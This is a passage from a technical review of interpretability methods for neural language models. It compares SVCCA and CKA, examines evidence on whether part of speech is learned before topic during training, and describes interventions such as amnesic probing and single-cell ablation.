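$$\text{CKA}(A,B)=\frac{\lVert B^\top A\rVert_F^2}{\lVert A^\top A\rVert_F\,\lVert B^\top B\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. It is closely related to CCA but weights each direction by its variance. The measure compares which pairs of words have similar hidden states in the two networks.

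The measures were tested on ten networks with the same design but different starting weights. Each layer was compared with the layers of another network to see whether the most similar one was in the same position. The table gives the percentage of correct matches, using average correlations for CCA and SVCCA. The ranges for transformers cover four points within each layer where hidden states can be taken.

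| Measure | Image networks | Transformer translation encoders |
|---|---|---|
| CCA | 1.4 | 85.3–94.9 |
| SVCCA | 9.9 | 75.9–89.5 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 73.6–95.6 |

On the image networks, SVCCA did no better than guessing, which would be right about 11 percent of the time with nine layers. Changing the threshold in step 1 did not help. In the transformer encoders, which process text, SVCCA usually found the right layer out of twelve, and CKA was not consistently better. Saphra and Lopez's LSTM passed a related check, because each layer was more similar to the same layer of the second language model than to the other layers of its own network. The case against SVCCA is therefore much weaker for language networks than the image results alone suggest, although those results are often cited as a reason to abandon the method.

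CKA would not resolve either counterexample. For the layer with the tag in one weak direction, linear CKA is about 0.0008, although a probe always predicts the tag correctly. For the similar layers without a shared tag, linear CKA is 0.9, the same as SVCCA. Weighting by variance makes sense for matching layers, but it gives even less weight to a weak direction that carries the tag.

### Evaluations since 2024

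CKA has since become the more common choice. *Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) describes SVCCA as largely superseded for comparing networks with different starting weights. The paper is about unlearning, which means trying to remove the effect of certain training data from a trained model. Unlearned models looked more similar to a retrained reference model under SVCCA than under CKA, so the choice of measure can affect how successful the unlearning seems.

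SVCCA is still used, but sometimes with a different formula. *Looking Inside LLMs* (2026) describes the 99 percent cut and then replaces the average with a sum of transformed correlations. The transformation stretches values near 1, so that 0.5 becomes 0.55 but 0.99 becomes 2.65. *Spectral Analysis of Representational Similarity with Limited Neurons* (2025) keeps the top ten directions of each layer and averages the squared correlations. Ten correlations of 0.6 would give a score of 0.6 under the usual formula and 0.36 under this one. To judge a score of 0.4, a reader needs to know the formula and a reference point from the same study, such as Saphra and Lopez's 0.64.

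According to *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026), CKA can be spuriously high when there are many cells relative to the number of examples, and recording only some of a network's cells distorts both CKA and SVCCA. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) adds that searching many pairs of layers for the best match inflates the result, because some pairs will score highly by chance. Saphra and Lopez avoided this problem by deciding in advance which layers to compare.

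No measure seems to be best for every purpose. *ReSi* (2024) is a benchmark that applies six tests to 24 similarity measures on graph, language and image networks, to help researchers choose a measure for a particular kind of network. It did not vary the settings of individual measures, so it doesn't show how many directions SVCCA should keep. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) sorts measures by how freely they let one representation map onto another, from matching single cells to applying any linear map. Allowing a more flexible map increases the measured agreement, much as using a more powerful probe increases tagging accuracy.

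A definition based on information runs into a familiar problem. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) calls two representations $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ similar if they contain exactly the same information about the input $X$:

$$I(X;Z_2\mid Z_1)=I(X;Z_1\mid Z_2)=0$$

Pimentel and colleagues argued that a hidden state almost always determines the words that produced it. If so, a language model, a tagger and an untrained LSTM that have read the same words all satisfy this definition of similarity. The study therefore uses practical measures of usable information, so the dispute over similarity, like the one over probes, becomes a question of what another network can easily extract.

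### Similarity as an average over many probes

*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (2024) makes the connection between the two methods explicit. If two linear decoders, one for each layer, are trained to predict a random number assigned to each word in a text, their predictions will agree to some extent. The paper shows that several popular similarity measures are equivalent to this agreement averaged over many sets of random numbers, and that they differ mainly in how they penalize large decoder weights.

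Similarity is thus an average over a very wide range of possible labels, while a probe tests just one set, so similarity can be a poor guide to part of speech. Linear contrasts among 17 tags take up at most 16 directions. If the tagger's layer keeps 200 directions, those 16 contribute at most 8 percent of the maximum SVCCA score, and most of the score depends on whatever else the two networks share.

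One remedy is to compare the language model's layer with the tagger's output scores, one per tag, instead of its whole hidden state. Raghu and colleagues made a similar comparison in an image network, between each layer and the output score for a single class. The layers became sensitive to fire engines earlier than to breeds of dog, and the curves for similar breeds were close together.

Applied to a tagger, this would remove the directions unrelated to tags. It would also remove most of the difference between similarity and probing. When one side of the comparison is a single column of scores, CCA finds the weighted sum of the layer's cells that best predicts that column, which is linear regression. The result is a linear probe trained to predict the tagger's output instead of the tags. It would still need no annotated text beyond the tagger's training data, but it would face the same objections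 as other linear probes, including that it might rely on word identity.

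## Whether part of speech is learned before topic

Saphra and Lopez concluded from their similarity curves that an LSTM language model learns part of speech early in training and continues to learn topic until the end. Later studies of transformers confirmed that part of speech is learned early. But the most detailed of those that included topic found that most of the learning about topic happens in the same short period.

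### Three readings of "first"

The claim that a model learns part of speech first can mean three things:

- Part of speech reaches its final level sooner.
- Part of speech rises faster.
- The model represents part of speech better than topic at every point in training.

In Saphra and Lopez's 2018 paper, similarity to the part-of-speech tagger starts high, peaks early, then falls slightly and settles, while similarity to the topic tagger rises throughout. This supports the first reading. In their 2019 paper, they did not rescale the curves, and the topic curve is both the lowest and the slowest to settle. This also supports the third reading, at least for taggers that predict the next tag.

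Invented numbers show how much the rescaling in the 2018 figure can matter if each curve gets its own scale.

| Epoch | Part of speech | Topic | Part of speech, rescaled | Topic, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.28 | 0.03 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 5 | 0.36 | 0.08 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| 20 | 0.37 | 0.10 | 0.93 | 1.00 |
| 50 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

On the original scale, part of speech is always ahead, and it gains 0.08 between epochs 1 and 5 while topic gains 0.05. After rescaling, topic gains 0.50 over the same epochs while part of speech gains 0.20, and topic is ahead at epoch 20. Rescaling therefore changes the answer under both the second and third readings.

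Part of speech is learned before topic if progress is measured as a share of the maximum score, since it reaches 90 percent of its maximum at epoch 5 and topic does not until epoch 20. But part of speech was already at 70 percent at epoch 1. If progress is measured as a share of the improvement since epoch 1, the order reverses, with topic reaching 90 percent by epoch 20 and part of speech only by epoch 50. This matters for the later studies because most of them measure progress as a share of the final score.

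Part-of-speech similarity in the 2018 curve stops rising when the optimizer first cuts its step size, so the cut may also have caused the peak. Saphra and Lopez attribute the change to diminishing returns from representing syntax, but smaller steps slow all learning. Topic similarity kept rising after the cut, so the step size can't be the whole explanation.

One original reason to expect this order was that Raghu and colleagues had found that lower layers settled first. But in the two-layer LSTM, Saphra and Lopez found that the first layer settled slightly after the second. They suggest that, because their training text was much larger, the model had already passed the stage at which the lower layer is ahead.

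### Gradient concentration

The 2018 paper has a second line of evidence, which comes from the gradients used in training. The gradient at a hidden state is a vector with one number per cell, which gives the effect on the loss of a small change in that cell. Saphra and Lopez measured how far a gradient $g$ is concentrated in a few cells:

$$c(g)=\frac{\lVert g\rVert_2}{\lVert g\rVert_1}=\frac{\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}}{\sum_i |g_i|}$$

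With four cells, the gradient (1, 1, 1, 1) has a concentration of 2/4, or 0.5, the lowest possible value. The gradient (4, 0, 0, 0) has a concentration of 1, the highest possible. The minimum for $d$ cells is $1/\sqrt{d}$.

They used the gradient that the softmax sends back to the top recurrent layer. Because the softmax shares its weights with the embedding table, this gradient has a simple form, in which $e_w$ is the embedding of word $w$:

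$$g_t=\sum_w P(w\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)\,e_w-e_{x_{t+1}}$$

The gradient is the average embedding of the words the model predicted, minus the embedding of the word that actually came next. If the gradient is concentrated, the two embeddings therefore differ mainly in a few cells.

Saphra and Lopez averaged the gradient concentration over each word's occurrences, then correlated this average with the word's frequency. Frequent words had more concentrated gradients, and the correlation grew during training. It started high and soon levelled off for closed classes, such as pronouns and prepositions, but kept rising for open classes, such as nouns and verbs.

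In their interpretation, closed-class words clearly signal part of speech, so the network uses them early to build its syntactic structure. Open-class words are more numerous and often ambiguous, like "report", but they are essential for topic. Their growing concentration would mean that the network starts learning topic once it has learned part of speech.

Concentration is weak evidence for "syntax first, topic later". A flat correlation between concentration and word frequency doesn't mean that concentration has stopped changing. If the concentrations of three closed-class words double from 0.05, 0.06 and 0.07 to 0.10, 0.12 and 0.14, their correlation with frequency stays the same. The concentration ratio also doesn't measure the size of the gradient. Once the model predicts "the" well, the gradient for that word is small and changes the network very little, however concentrated it is.

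Open-class words also matter for much more than topic. A network will keep changing how it handles them while it is still learning which verbs take an object, or whether "report" is a noun. Connecting the pattern with topic would require comparing open-class words of similar frequency, such as "make", which occurs in articles on any subject, and "goal", which is much more common in articles on football. Saphra and Lopez treated the result as a suggestion to test with SVCCA, so the evidence about topic comes from the similarity curves.

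### ALBERT and RoBERTa during training

Chiang, Huang and Lee (2020), in *Pretrained Language Model Embryology*, found a similar difference between word classes in ALBERT. They trained the model for a million steps and tested how well it could identify each input word from that word's final hidden state, and how well it could predict masked words. In the first test, ALBERT learned determiners, prepositions and other function words first, followed by verbs, adverbs, adjectives, nouns and proper nouns. It learned to predict masked words in a similar order, but more slowly and less accurately.

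They divided each curve by its accuracy at the end of training, so this order applies only to the first reading. It also applies to words rather than tags. A model could distinguish "in" from "on" without grouping them as prepositions, and a class with few members is easier to memorize.

Chiang and colleagues trained linear probes for part of speech, phrase labels, coreference and semantic roles. On layer 8, performance on all four tasks improved along similar curves. The two syntactic tasks improved quickly in the first 100,000 steps and then stopped improving, while semantic roles peaked at about 150,000 steps and then declined slightly. They conclude that syntactic and semantic knowledge develop at the same time, but they did not test topic.

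In *Probing Across Time*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) compared a wider range of abilities in RoBERTa, a model closely related to BERT. They trained it for a million updates and tested about 62 checkpoints, spaced more closely in the first 12,800 updates. For each test, they recorded how many updates the model needed to reach 97 percent of its best score. On linear probes for tags and other linguistic labels, it reached that level after 20 percent of training on average. Choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair took 36 percent, and most tests of facts and common sense took more than half.

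This order held when they trained on Wikipedia, news or stories alone, and with 4, 12 or 36 gigabytes of text. However, the paper first describes the measure as 97 percent of the maximum score and later as 97 percent of the improvement. For a probe that rises from 60 to 95 percent accuracy, the first is 92.2 percent and the second is 94.0 percent, and the extra 1.8 points may take a long time to gain.

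Topic is not tested here either, and tests of facts are a poor substitute because a model can identify a text as being about Hawaii long before it can complete "Barack Obama was born in" with "Honolulu".

The same study points to another explanation for the flat probe curves that led Saphra and Lopez to give up probes. In a pilot study, Liu and colleagues found that probes with hidden layers sometimes scored close to the highest even on a RoBERTa with random weights. Liu and colleagues could not use such probes to see what the model was learning, so they switched to linear ones, which did show an improvement. Saphra and Lopez's probes also had a hidden layer, so their flat curves may reflect that choice as well as the late start of their measurements.

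### Part of speech and topic in BERT

The 2023 study by Müller-Eberstein and colleagues is the closest to a direct test, since it follows both part of speech and topic through training. They used MultiBERTs, a published set of BERT models trained from different random starting weights for 2 million updates. The first published checkpoint after the start comes at update 20,000, and by then many of the probes had nearly reached their final scores. So the researchers repeated the first part of training and saved 29 early checkpoints for each of five sets of starting weights. Adding 29 published checkpoints for each set gave 290 models. They trained one probe per model for each of nine tasks, or 2,610 probes in total.

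Each probe was linear and read a weighted mixture of all layers, with the weights learned along with the probe. The researchers scored each probe by variational codelength and by macro-F1, which averages F1 over the classes so that rare ones count as much as common ones. They reported codelength as a ratio to its value for the untrained model, so a lower ratio means training made the labels easier to extract.

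Most of the improvement in F1 came between updates 1,000 and 10,000.

| Task | When the F1 score approaches its final level |
|---|---|
| Part of speech, newsgroup topic | Above 90 percent of final F1 by about update 10,000 |
| Syntactic dependencies, coreference | Around update 100,000 |
| Names of people, places and organizations | Still rising after update 100,000 |
| Sentiment, inference between sentences | Early growth, then a small further gain after update 100,000 |

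Semantic tagging followed a similar pattern to part of speech and topic, but its scores varied more. Question answering stayed mostly near chance because it was too hard for a linear probe.

Part of speech and topic therefore both pass the threshold within the first 0.5 percent of training. By this measure, BERT doesn't learn topic long after part of speech. The two may not be learned at the same time, though, because a model could learn part of speech at update 3,000 and topic at update 8,000.

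The threshold also favours part of speech. Probes on the untrained models already scored above 60 percent on it, probably because they memorized the random word vectors. If the part-of-speech score rose from 60 to 90, it would reach the threshold of 81 after 70 percent of its improvement (21 of 30 points). A score that rose from 5 to 50 would reach its threshold of 45 after 89 percent (40 of 45 points).

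After update 10,000, the F1 score for part of speech hardly changed, but the codelength kept falling, so the tags were still becoming easier to extract. Scores for most individual tags had settled by then, but nouns kept improving. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues attribute this to the model's growing knowledge of the things that nouns refer to. The improvement in nouns is also relevant to gradient concentration, because it shows that continued learning about open-class words can improve part of speech itself and need not be a move towards topic.

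The topic labels also behaved unlike a high-level property across layers. Late in training, the topic probe relied more on the lower layers, while the syntax probes settled on the middle ones. The directions that the topic probe used had more in common with those for names and semantic tags than with those for the other tasks. A probe that recognizes newsgroups by their names and vocabulary would produce this pattern, and such clues need little context.

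### Sources of the disagreement

The LSTM and BERT studies differ in at least five ways that could affect the order.

| | LSTM (Saphra and Lopez) | BERT (Müller-Eberstein and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Available context | Earlier words, carried in memory | Words on both sides, through attention |
| Topic label | 100 Wikipedia articles | 20 newsgroups |
| Part-of-speech label | Next tag in the main comparison | Current tag |
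| Measure | Similarity to a separately trained tagger | F1 and codelength of a linear probe |
| First trained checkpoint | After about 162,000 updates | Well before update 1,000 |

The last difference alone may resolve much of the conflict. Müller-Eberstein and colleagues count 133 million subword tokens in the first 10,000 updates, fewer than the 227 million tokens that the LSTM had read by its first checkpoint. If the LSTM learned at a similar pace, it would have learned most of what it would learn about both properties by that checkpoint, and the published curves would show only later adjustments. The comparison is rough, because BERT learns only from the words hidden from it, about 15 percent of the text, while an LSTM learns from every word.

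The choice of measure may matter too, since topic similarity can rise without any change in how easily a probe can find the topic. Even within the BERT study, part-of-speech results stop improving at different points under F1 and codelength.

The labels probably also affect the result. Newsgroup posts have distinctive vocabulary, and a linear probe needs only the information about it that each vector retains. The article tagger, by contrast, had to choose among 100 classes, apparently from little more than a sentence. Architecture could also contribute, since an LSTM has to learn to retain useful words, whereas BERT can attend to the whole passage from the first training update.

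Two experiments would separate these causes. The first would save LSTM checkpoints from the first few thousand updates and measure the codelength of part of speech and article identity in each. The second would compare the BERT checkpoints with separately trained taggers. If topic lagged in the first experiment, the cause would be the architecture or the label, and if it lagged only in the second, the cause would be the measure.

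### Checkpoint studies since 2025

In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence on architecture by applying the same kind of probe to Pythia, a family of transformers that, like the LSTM, predict the next word from left to right. They trained models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, and had ten runs of each size with different random seeds. Their seven tasks included part of speech and newsgroup topic.

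For most tasks, F1 began to improve around step 1,000, rose quickly until step 10,000 and then stayed stable, except in the smallest models. The curves for different model sizes had an average correlation of 0.99. A model therefore doesn't need to read in both directions for F1 to rise early. Van der Wal and colleagues describe the tasks together and draw no conclusion about whether part of speech is learned before topic.

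They note that these phases resemble those in BERT and follow trajectories similar to the LSTM's. The resemblance is looser than it appears from the step numbers, because a Pythia step covers about 2.1 million tokens and an LSTM update covers 1,400. The LSTM's first epoch has more updates than Pythia's entire 143,000-step training, but only as many tokens as about 108 Pythia steps. So whether the LSTM's first checkpoint is early or late depends on whether one counts updates or tokens.

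Jian and Manning (2026), in *Humans and transformer LMs*, looked at finer distinctions, between classes of verbs. They followed GPT-2's predictions during training after verbs such as "give" and "go". Both can precede "to the", but "gave to the" leads to a recipient and "went to the" to a place. The predicted words began to differ between these two classes about 50 training steps before they began to differ between verbs of the same class, and the difference between classes was clear by step 300. For another pair of classes, both differences appeared together.

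This supports the view that models learn broad categories early and the usage of individual words gradually. It fits less well with the view that models learn syntax strictly before meaning, because recipients and places are categories of meaning. It also does not show that models learn categories first because they are abstract. A category occurs more often than any of its members, so frequency could explain the order instead.

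*Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) searched Pythia and OLMo checkpoints for features, meaning directions in the hidden states that respond to particular patterns in the text. Early checkpoints, after 1 billion or 4 billion tokens, mostly had features for suffixes, irregular plurals and similar patterns. Later checkpoints had more features for abstract grammatical functions and for names. For OLMo, the study ranked features by their effect on subject–verb agreement, so it would miss topic features that didn't help with agreement.

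Shirin Abkenar, Fu and colleagues (2026) report in *Tracing Morphology, Semantics, and Divergence in Language Acquisition* that models acquire word forms well before meaning. To test word forms, they compared the probabilities of a correct and an incorrect ending, such as "books." and "book." after "I love". Pythia began to improve by about 100 million training tokens and levelled off between 1 billion and 10 billion. To test meaning, they measured how similar each word's embedding was to its final version. This similarity began to rise well after 1 billion tokens and levelled off after 100 billion.

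The two curves can't show which was learned first, because they measure different things. A model can reliably prefer "books" while its embedding of "books" is still changing, and that embedding contains information about the plural as well as the meaning. If Shirin Abkenar and colleagues had also measured word forms by embedding stability, those might have appeared late too.

Models trained on audio learn part of speech late. *Tracking the emergence of linguistic structure in self-supervised models learning from speech* (2026) fitted curves to probe scores and found that acoustic measures peaked first in two of its models, then measures of phones, syllables and words, and finally part of speech and syntax. A text model is given words as input, so part of speech is among the simplest things left for it to learn.

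### Frequency, context and competition

Word frequency is the explanation with the best direct evidence. Chang and Bergen (2021), in *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, trained two LSTMs and two transformers and measured when each model learned 611 common English words. They averaged each word's surprisal, $-\log_2 P(w)$, over its occurrences, and counted the word as learned when this average had fallen halfway from the level of random guessing to the lowest value the model reached.

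Frequency alone explained 91 to 94 percent of the variation in when the models learned the words. They learned words such as "the", "and" and "she" first and words such as "zebra" and "popsicle" last. Once Chang and Bergen accounted for frequency and other properties of the words, function words no longer had an advantage. The two left-to-right models learned them, along with nouns, later than verbs and adjectives. This suggests that ALBERT learns function words early more because they are common than because of their grammatical role, and the same may be true of the early concentration of closed-class words in the LSTM.

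Their definition of learning strengthens the effect of frequency. For the word "for" in the LSTM, the halfway point between 14.9 and 4.4 bits of surprisal is about 9.7. A model that predicts words only from their frequency assigns 6.6 bits to a word that makes up 1 percent of the text. Very common words therefore count as learned before the model uses any context.

Frequency could delay the learning of topic in a similar way. In Saphra and Lopez's training text, a word that just meets the minimum of 100 occurrences appears about once in 1,600 updates, whereas almost every update contains many determiners followed by nouns. One could test this by comparing part-of-speech distinctions and topics that depend on equally common words. If frequency causes the delay, the gap between when the model learns part of speech and when it learns topic should mostly disappear.

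Saphra and Lopez prefer the explanation that the LSTM gets better at remembering content words during training, which would help with topic more than with part of speech. They base this on Khandelwal and colleagues, who studied fully trained models and so could not show this improvement. Chang and Bergen provide some of the missing evidence. The predictions of all four of their models first resembled predictions based on each word's overall frequency, then ones based on the neighbouring words, and only later drew on richer information. The previous word often narrows down the next word's part of speech, as "these" does, but it seldom identifies a topic.

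The transformers went through the same stages, although attention gives them no built-in preference for neighbouring words. Local patterns may be easier to learn from text. A short delay of this kind would fit the BERT results, because BERT could still learn both properties within 10,000 updates. Repeating Khandelwal and colleagues' deletion tests at every LSTM checkpoint would show whether the model relies more on distant words as topic similarity grows.

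The remaining explanation is that learning part of speech slows the learning of other features. Saphra and Lopez cite Combes and colleagues (2018) on gradient starvation, in which frequent and unambiguous features slow the learning of rarer ones. For example, if the brightness of each training image depends on its class, a network can classify the images by brightness. Its errors then become small, so training teaches it little about the shapes.

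This is less likely to happen in a language model, because knowing the next word's part of speech leaves most of the prediction task unsolved. Suppose the model is certain that the next word is a noun and divides its probability equally among 5,000 nouns. The correct noun has a probability of 0.0002, so the gradient on its score is $0.0002-1$, which is close to the maximum magnitude of 1. The model therefore still gets a strong training signal to learn which nouns suit the topic. Part of speech might compete with topic for space in the hidden state, but that is a different mechanism.

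Saphra and Lopez also raise the opposite possibility, that syntax is a scaffold for learning meaning. They propose removing the correlation between a model's hidden states and one aspect of language during training. If a model prevented from representing part of speech learned topic sooner, that would suggest the two compete, whereas if it learned topic later, that would suggest scaffolding.

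## Whether the language model uses what a probe finds

Saphra and Lopez proposed keeping one aspect of language out of a model's hidden states during training. Other researchers have similarly altered the hidden states of trained models and measured the effect on predictions, to test whether the models use the information that a probe finds. These experiments have confirmed that LSTM language models use grammatical number and that BERT uses part of speech. They have also shown that some properties a probe finds easily have little or no effect on the predictions.

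### A readable feature with no effect

Suppose a tiny network must choose between "was" and "were" after a subject such as "the cat near the houses". Cell $a$ is +1 if the subject is singular and −1 if it is plural. Cell $b$ is +1 if the subject is an animal and −1 if it isn't. Each cell copies its own value from word to word, and neither affects the other. The output layer computes

$$\text{score(was)}=2a+0b,\qquad \text{score(were)}=-2a+0b$$

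and a softmax turns the scores into probabilities.

| Hidden state before the verb | $a$ | $b$ | Probability of "was", percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | +1 | +1 | 98.2 |
| Cell $b$ reversed | +1 | −1 | 98.2 |
| Cell $a$ reversed | −1 | +1 | 1.8 |

A linear probe can read both properties with perfect accuracy, but the network uses only number. Selectivity and codelength would not reveal the difference because, like accuracy, they are computed without the output weights.

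Equal nonzero output weights, such as 3 for both words, would also leave $b$ with no effect, because a softmax depends only on the differences between scores.

Training does little to erase such a feature. If information about animals helped to predict the verb, training would give $b$ different weights for the two words. Otherwise, changing $b$ doesn't affect the loss, so the gradient at $b$ is zero and the feature can stay.

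### Properties that cannot help the task

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, tested whether real networks encode properties that are useless for their task. They trained models on natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. To make tense useless for this task, they kept only pairs whose main verbs were both in the past tense, about 70,000 of the 393,000 training pairs. They built two more control datasets in the same way, one with only singular subjects and one with only singular objects.

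They then trained probes to predict the property from the models' sentence vectors, using other sentences that included both values of the property. For comparison, they trained the same models on equally large random samples of the original pairs. The table gives probe accuracy in percent for an LSTM that reads in both directions and uses its last hidden state as the sentence vector. Chance accuracy is 50 percent.

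| Property | Trained on random sample | Trained on control dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Tense | 80.4 | 78.4 |
| Subject number | 81.5 | 78.9 |
| Object number | 72.7 | 72.8 |

Across all four model designs, probe accuracy after training on the control datasets was between 72 and 83 percent. The probes could not have reached this accuracy by memorizing words, because the words that reveal the property differed between the probes' training and test text.

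Much of the information came from the models' GloVe word embeddings. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random embeddings instead, probe accuracy on tense fell from 82.5 to 61.4 percent for an LSTM that averages its hidden states. Probes still scored above chance, and they again did about as well on models trained on the control datasets as on the others.

The control datasets probably still contained some present-tense pairs, because the rules used to sort the sentences agreed with established labels only 88 to 89 percent of the time. A separate experiment on artificial strings avoids this problem. The task was to decide whether two strings of letters began with the same letter, and the researchers inserted the letter "c" at random into half of the strings. Probes could tell whether a string contained "c" with accuracy well above chance, although this information was useless for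 the task. They did worse on models with smaller hidden states, which have less room for irrelevant information.

The same design would not work for part of speech in a language model, because no ordinary text consists only of nouns and knowing the next tag always helps to predict the next word. Testing whether a language model uses part of speech requires changing its hidden states.

### Correcting an LSTM's hidden states

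Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018), in *Under the Hood*, changed the hidden states of an LSTM language model with two layers of 650 cells, which other researchers had trained on Wikipedia. They tested the model on subject–verb agreement. For example, in "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the model is right if it gives "suggests" a higher probability than "suggest".

Probes for the number of the verb did much better when the model was going to get the verb right. On the second layer's hidden states, they averaged 90 percent for those sentences and 62 percent for sentences the model got wrong. The difference was already present at the subject, before any misleading noun had appeared, so the researchers intervened there:

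1. Run the LSTM up to the subject and stop.
2. Use the probe to predict whether the verb will be singular or plural.
3. Compare the prediction with the correct answer, and move the hidden state a small step in the direction that reduces the probe's error.
4. Let the LSTM read the rest of the sentence from the altered state.

They altered the hidden and cell states of both layers, each with its own probe. For a linear probe with weight vector $w$, the change is

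$$\tilde h=h+\eta\,(z-p)\,w$$

Here $p$ is the probability that the probe gives to a plural verb, $z$ is 1 if the verb should be plural and 0 otherwise, and $\eta$ is the step size, which was 0.5. If the verb should be plural and $p$ is 0.3, the step adds $0.35w$.

| Test sentences | Number | Correct before, percent | Correct after, percent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 41 | 78.1 | 85.4 |
| Nonsense versions | 369 | 70.7 | 75.6 |

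The nonsense versions replace words with random ones of the same grammatical form, so meaning is no help in choosing the verb.

The intervention raised the number of original sentences correct by only three, from 32 to 35. Even if no sentence got worse, McNemar's test would give $3^2/3=3$, which isn't significant. The nonsense versions are better evidence, with 18 more correct. That increase is significant unless the intervention changed the result for more than 84 sentences, counting both improvements and losses. However, nine versions of the same sentence are not independent tests.

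An improvement is also more convincing than a loss would be, because almost any damage to a hidden state can make predictions worse, while an arbitrary change is unlikely to favour the correct verb. The intervention hardly affected other words. In the example, the log-probabilities of the words between subject and verb changed by no more than 0.03, while that of the incorrect "suggest" fell from −5.70 to −6.44. Giulianelli and colleagues conclude that their probes find features that the LSTM uses. But the higher score doesn't measure how well the model uses number without help, because the intervention supplies the correct answer.

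A model can also fail to use information it has. In *Can LSTM Learn to Capture Agreement?* (2018), an LSTM learned to restore missing suffixes in Basque, a language with rich agreement. Probes showed that its hidden states largely contained the information needed for the right suffix even when it chose the wrong one. The English model's errors instead seem to start with a poor representation of the subject.

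### Removing single cells

Lakretz, Kruszewski and colleagues (2019), in *The emergence of number and syntax units in LSTM language models*, studied the same English LSTM by setting each of its 1,300 cells to zero, one at a time. They tested it on simple sentence patterns, with 600 sentences for each combination of singular and plural nouns. Two cells in the second layer stood out. Removing cell 988 affected only singular subjects, and removing cell 776 affected only plural ones. The table gives the percentage of correct verbs, with a dash where accuracy fell by less than 10 percent.

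| Example | Intact | Without 776 | Without 988 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The boy near the car greets | 99.2 | – | – |
| The boy near the cars greets | 87.2 | – | 54.2 |
| The boys near the car greet | 92.0 | 48.0 | – |
| The boys near the cars greet | 99.0 | 78.3 | – |
| Sentences from Wikipedia | 93.9 | 75.3 | – |

When the two nouns differ in number, removing the relevant cell lowers the model's accuracy to chance. When the verb follows the subject directly or after a few adverbs, removing either cell makes little difference, because other cells also carry number. The researchers trained a linear probe on all the cells except these two. Its output matched the subject's number at the subject and for a few words afterwards, but switched to the next noun's number when that noun appeared. They found ten of these short-range cells in the second layer, and removing all ten made agreement over short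 distances less accurate.

The LSTM thus keeps grammatical number in two forms and uses them at different distances. A probe trained at the subject can read either form and score equally well, so its accuracy doesn't show which form determines the verb's number after "the boys near the car".

The study also illustrates how to follow up on a probe. To find cells that track syntax, the researchers trained a linear regression to predict how many phrases were open at each word, then removed the cells with the largest weights. In most sentences with a noun between the subject and the verb, this hurt agreement more than removing random sets of cells did. One of the removed cells, 1150, stays active from the subject to the verb. Its unusually strong connections to the gates of both number cells keep their forget gates open and their input gates closed until the verb arrives. This mechanism explains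 how the model uses the number information that a probe can read.

### Amnesic probing

Part of speech is harder to test this way because there are many tags and no single cell is likely to hold them. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, instead removed everything that a linear probe could find. They tested BERT, whose hidden states have 768 numbers:

1. Train a linear probe to predict the tags from the last layer's hidden states.
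2. Remove the probe's directions from every hidden state.
3. Train a new probe on what is left and remove its directions too, repeating until a probe does no better than always guessing the most common tag.
4. Feed the altered hidden states into BERT's output layer and measure how often it predicts the right word.
5. Remove the same number of random directions from the original hidden states and compare the results.

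If a probe has a single weight vector $w$ of length 1, step 2 computes

$$h'=h-(w^\top h)\,w$$

For example, with $h=(3,1)$ and $w=(0.6,0.8)$, $w^\top h$ is 2.6 and $h'$ is $(1.44,-1.08)$. Then $w^\top h'$ is zero, so that probe gets no information from $h'$. A probe for 12 tags has 12 weight vectors, and the projection removes all of them. The step must be repeated because a property can occupy several directions, as grammatical number does in the LSTM. For the 12 coarse tags, it took 22 rounds.

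The table gives the results, in percent, when BERT sees the whole sentence. Before the intervention, BERT predicted 94 percent of words correctly, which is easy because the input includes the word itself.

| Property | Probe accuracy | Most common label | Directions removed | Words correct after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
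| Fine part of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Names | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Removing coarse part of speech does much more damage than removing random directions, including when BERT has to predict hidden words, the task it was trained on. On that task, removing part of speech lowers accuracy from 57.0 to 33.3 percent, while removing random directions lowers it to 54.6 percent.

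The removal lowers accuracy most for function words. On hidden words, accuracy falls from 82 to 17 percent for determiners and from 78 to 4 percent for conjunctions, but only from 43 to 34 percent for nouns. Knowing that a hidden word is a determiner leaves only a few candidates, whereas a noun could be any of thousands. After the removal, BERT often predicted a content word where a function word belonged, such as "rotate" instead of "and".

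### Why accuracy did not predict the damage

Elazar and colleagues tested six properties and found practically no correlation between how accurately a probe predicts a property and how much removing that property affects word prediction. For example, probes predict phrase boundaries more accurately than dependency labels, but removing phrase-boundary information does not harm word prediction.

The output layer helps to explain this. BERT scores each word $v$ by multiplying the hidden state with that word's output vector $e_v$. Removing the direction $w$ changes the score by

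$$-(w^\top h)(w^\top e_v)$$

The probe's accuracy depends only on how the first factor differs between tags. The damage from the removal also depends on how the second factor differs between words. If the second factor is the same for all words, as in the two-cell network, the removal shifts every word's score equally, so the predictions stay the same.

The model may also have finished using a property in earlier layers. When Elazar and colleagues removed information about where phrases end from each layer in turn, the loss on hidden words was largest at layer 6. The layer where a probe reads a property best isn't necessarily the one where the property matters most to the model. Coarse part of speech mattered most for predicting hidden words around layer 3 and again at layer 12, but a probe could read it accurately only towards the top layers.

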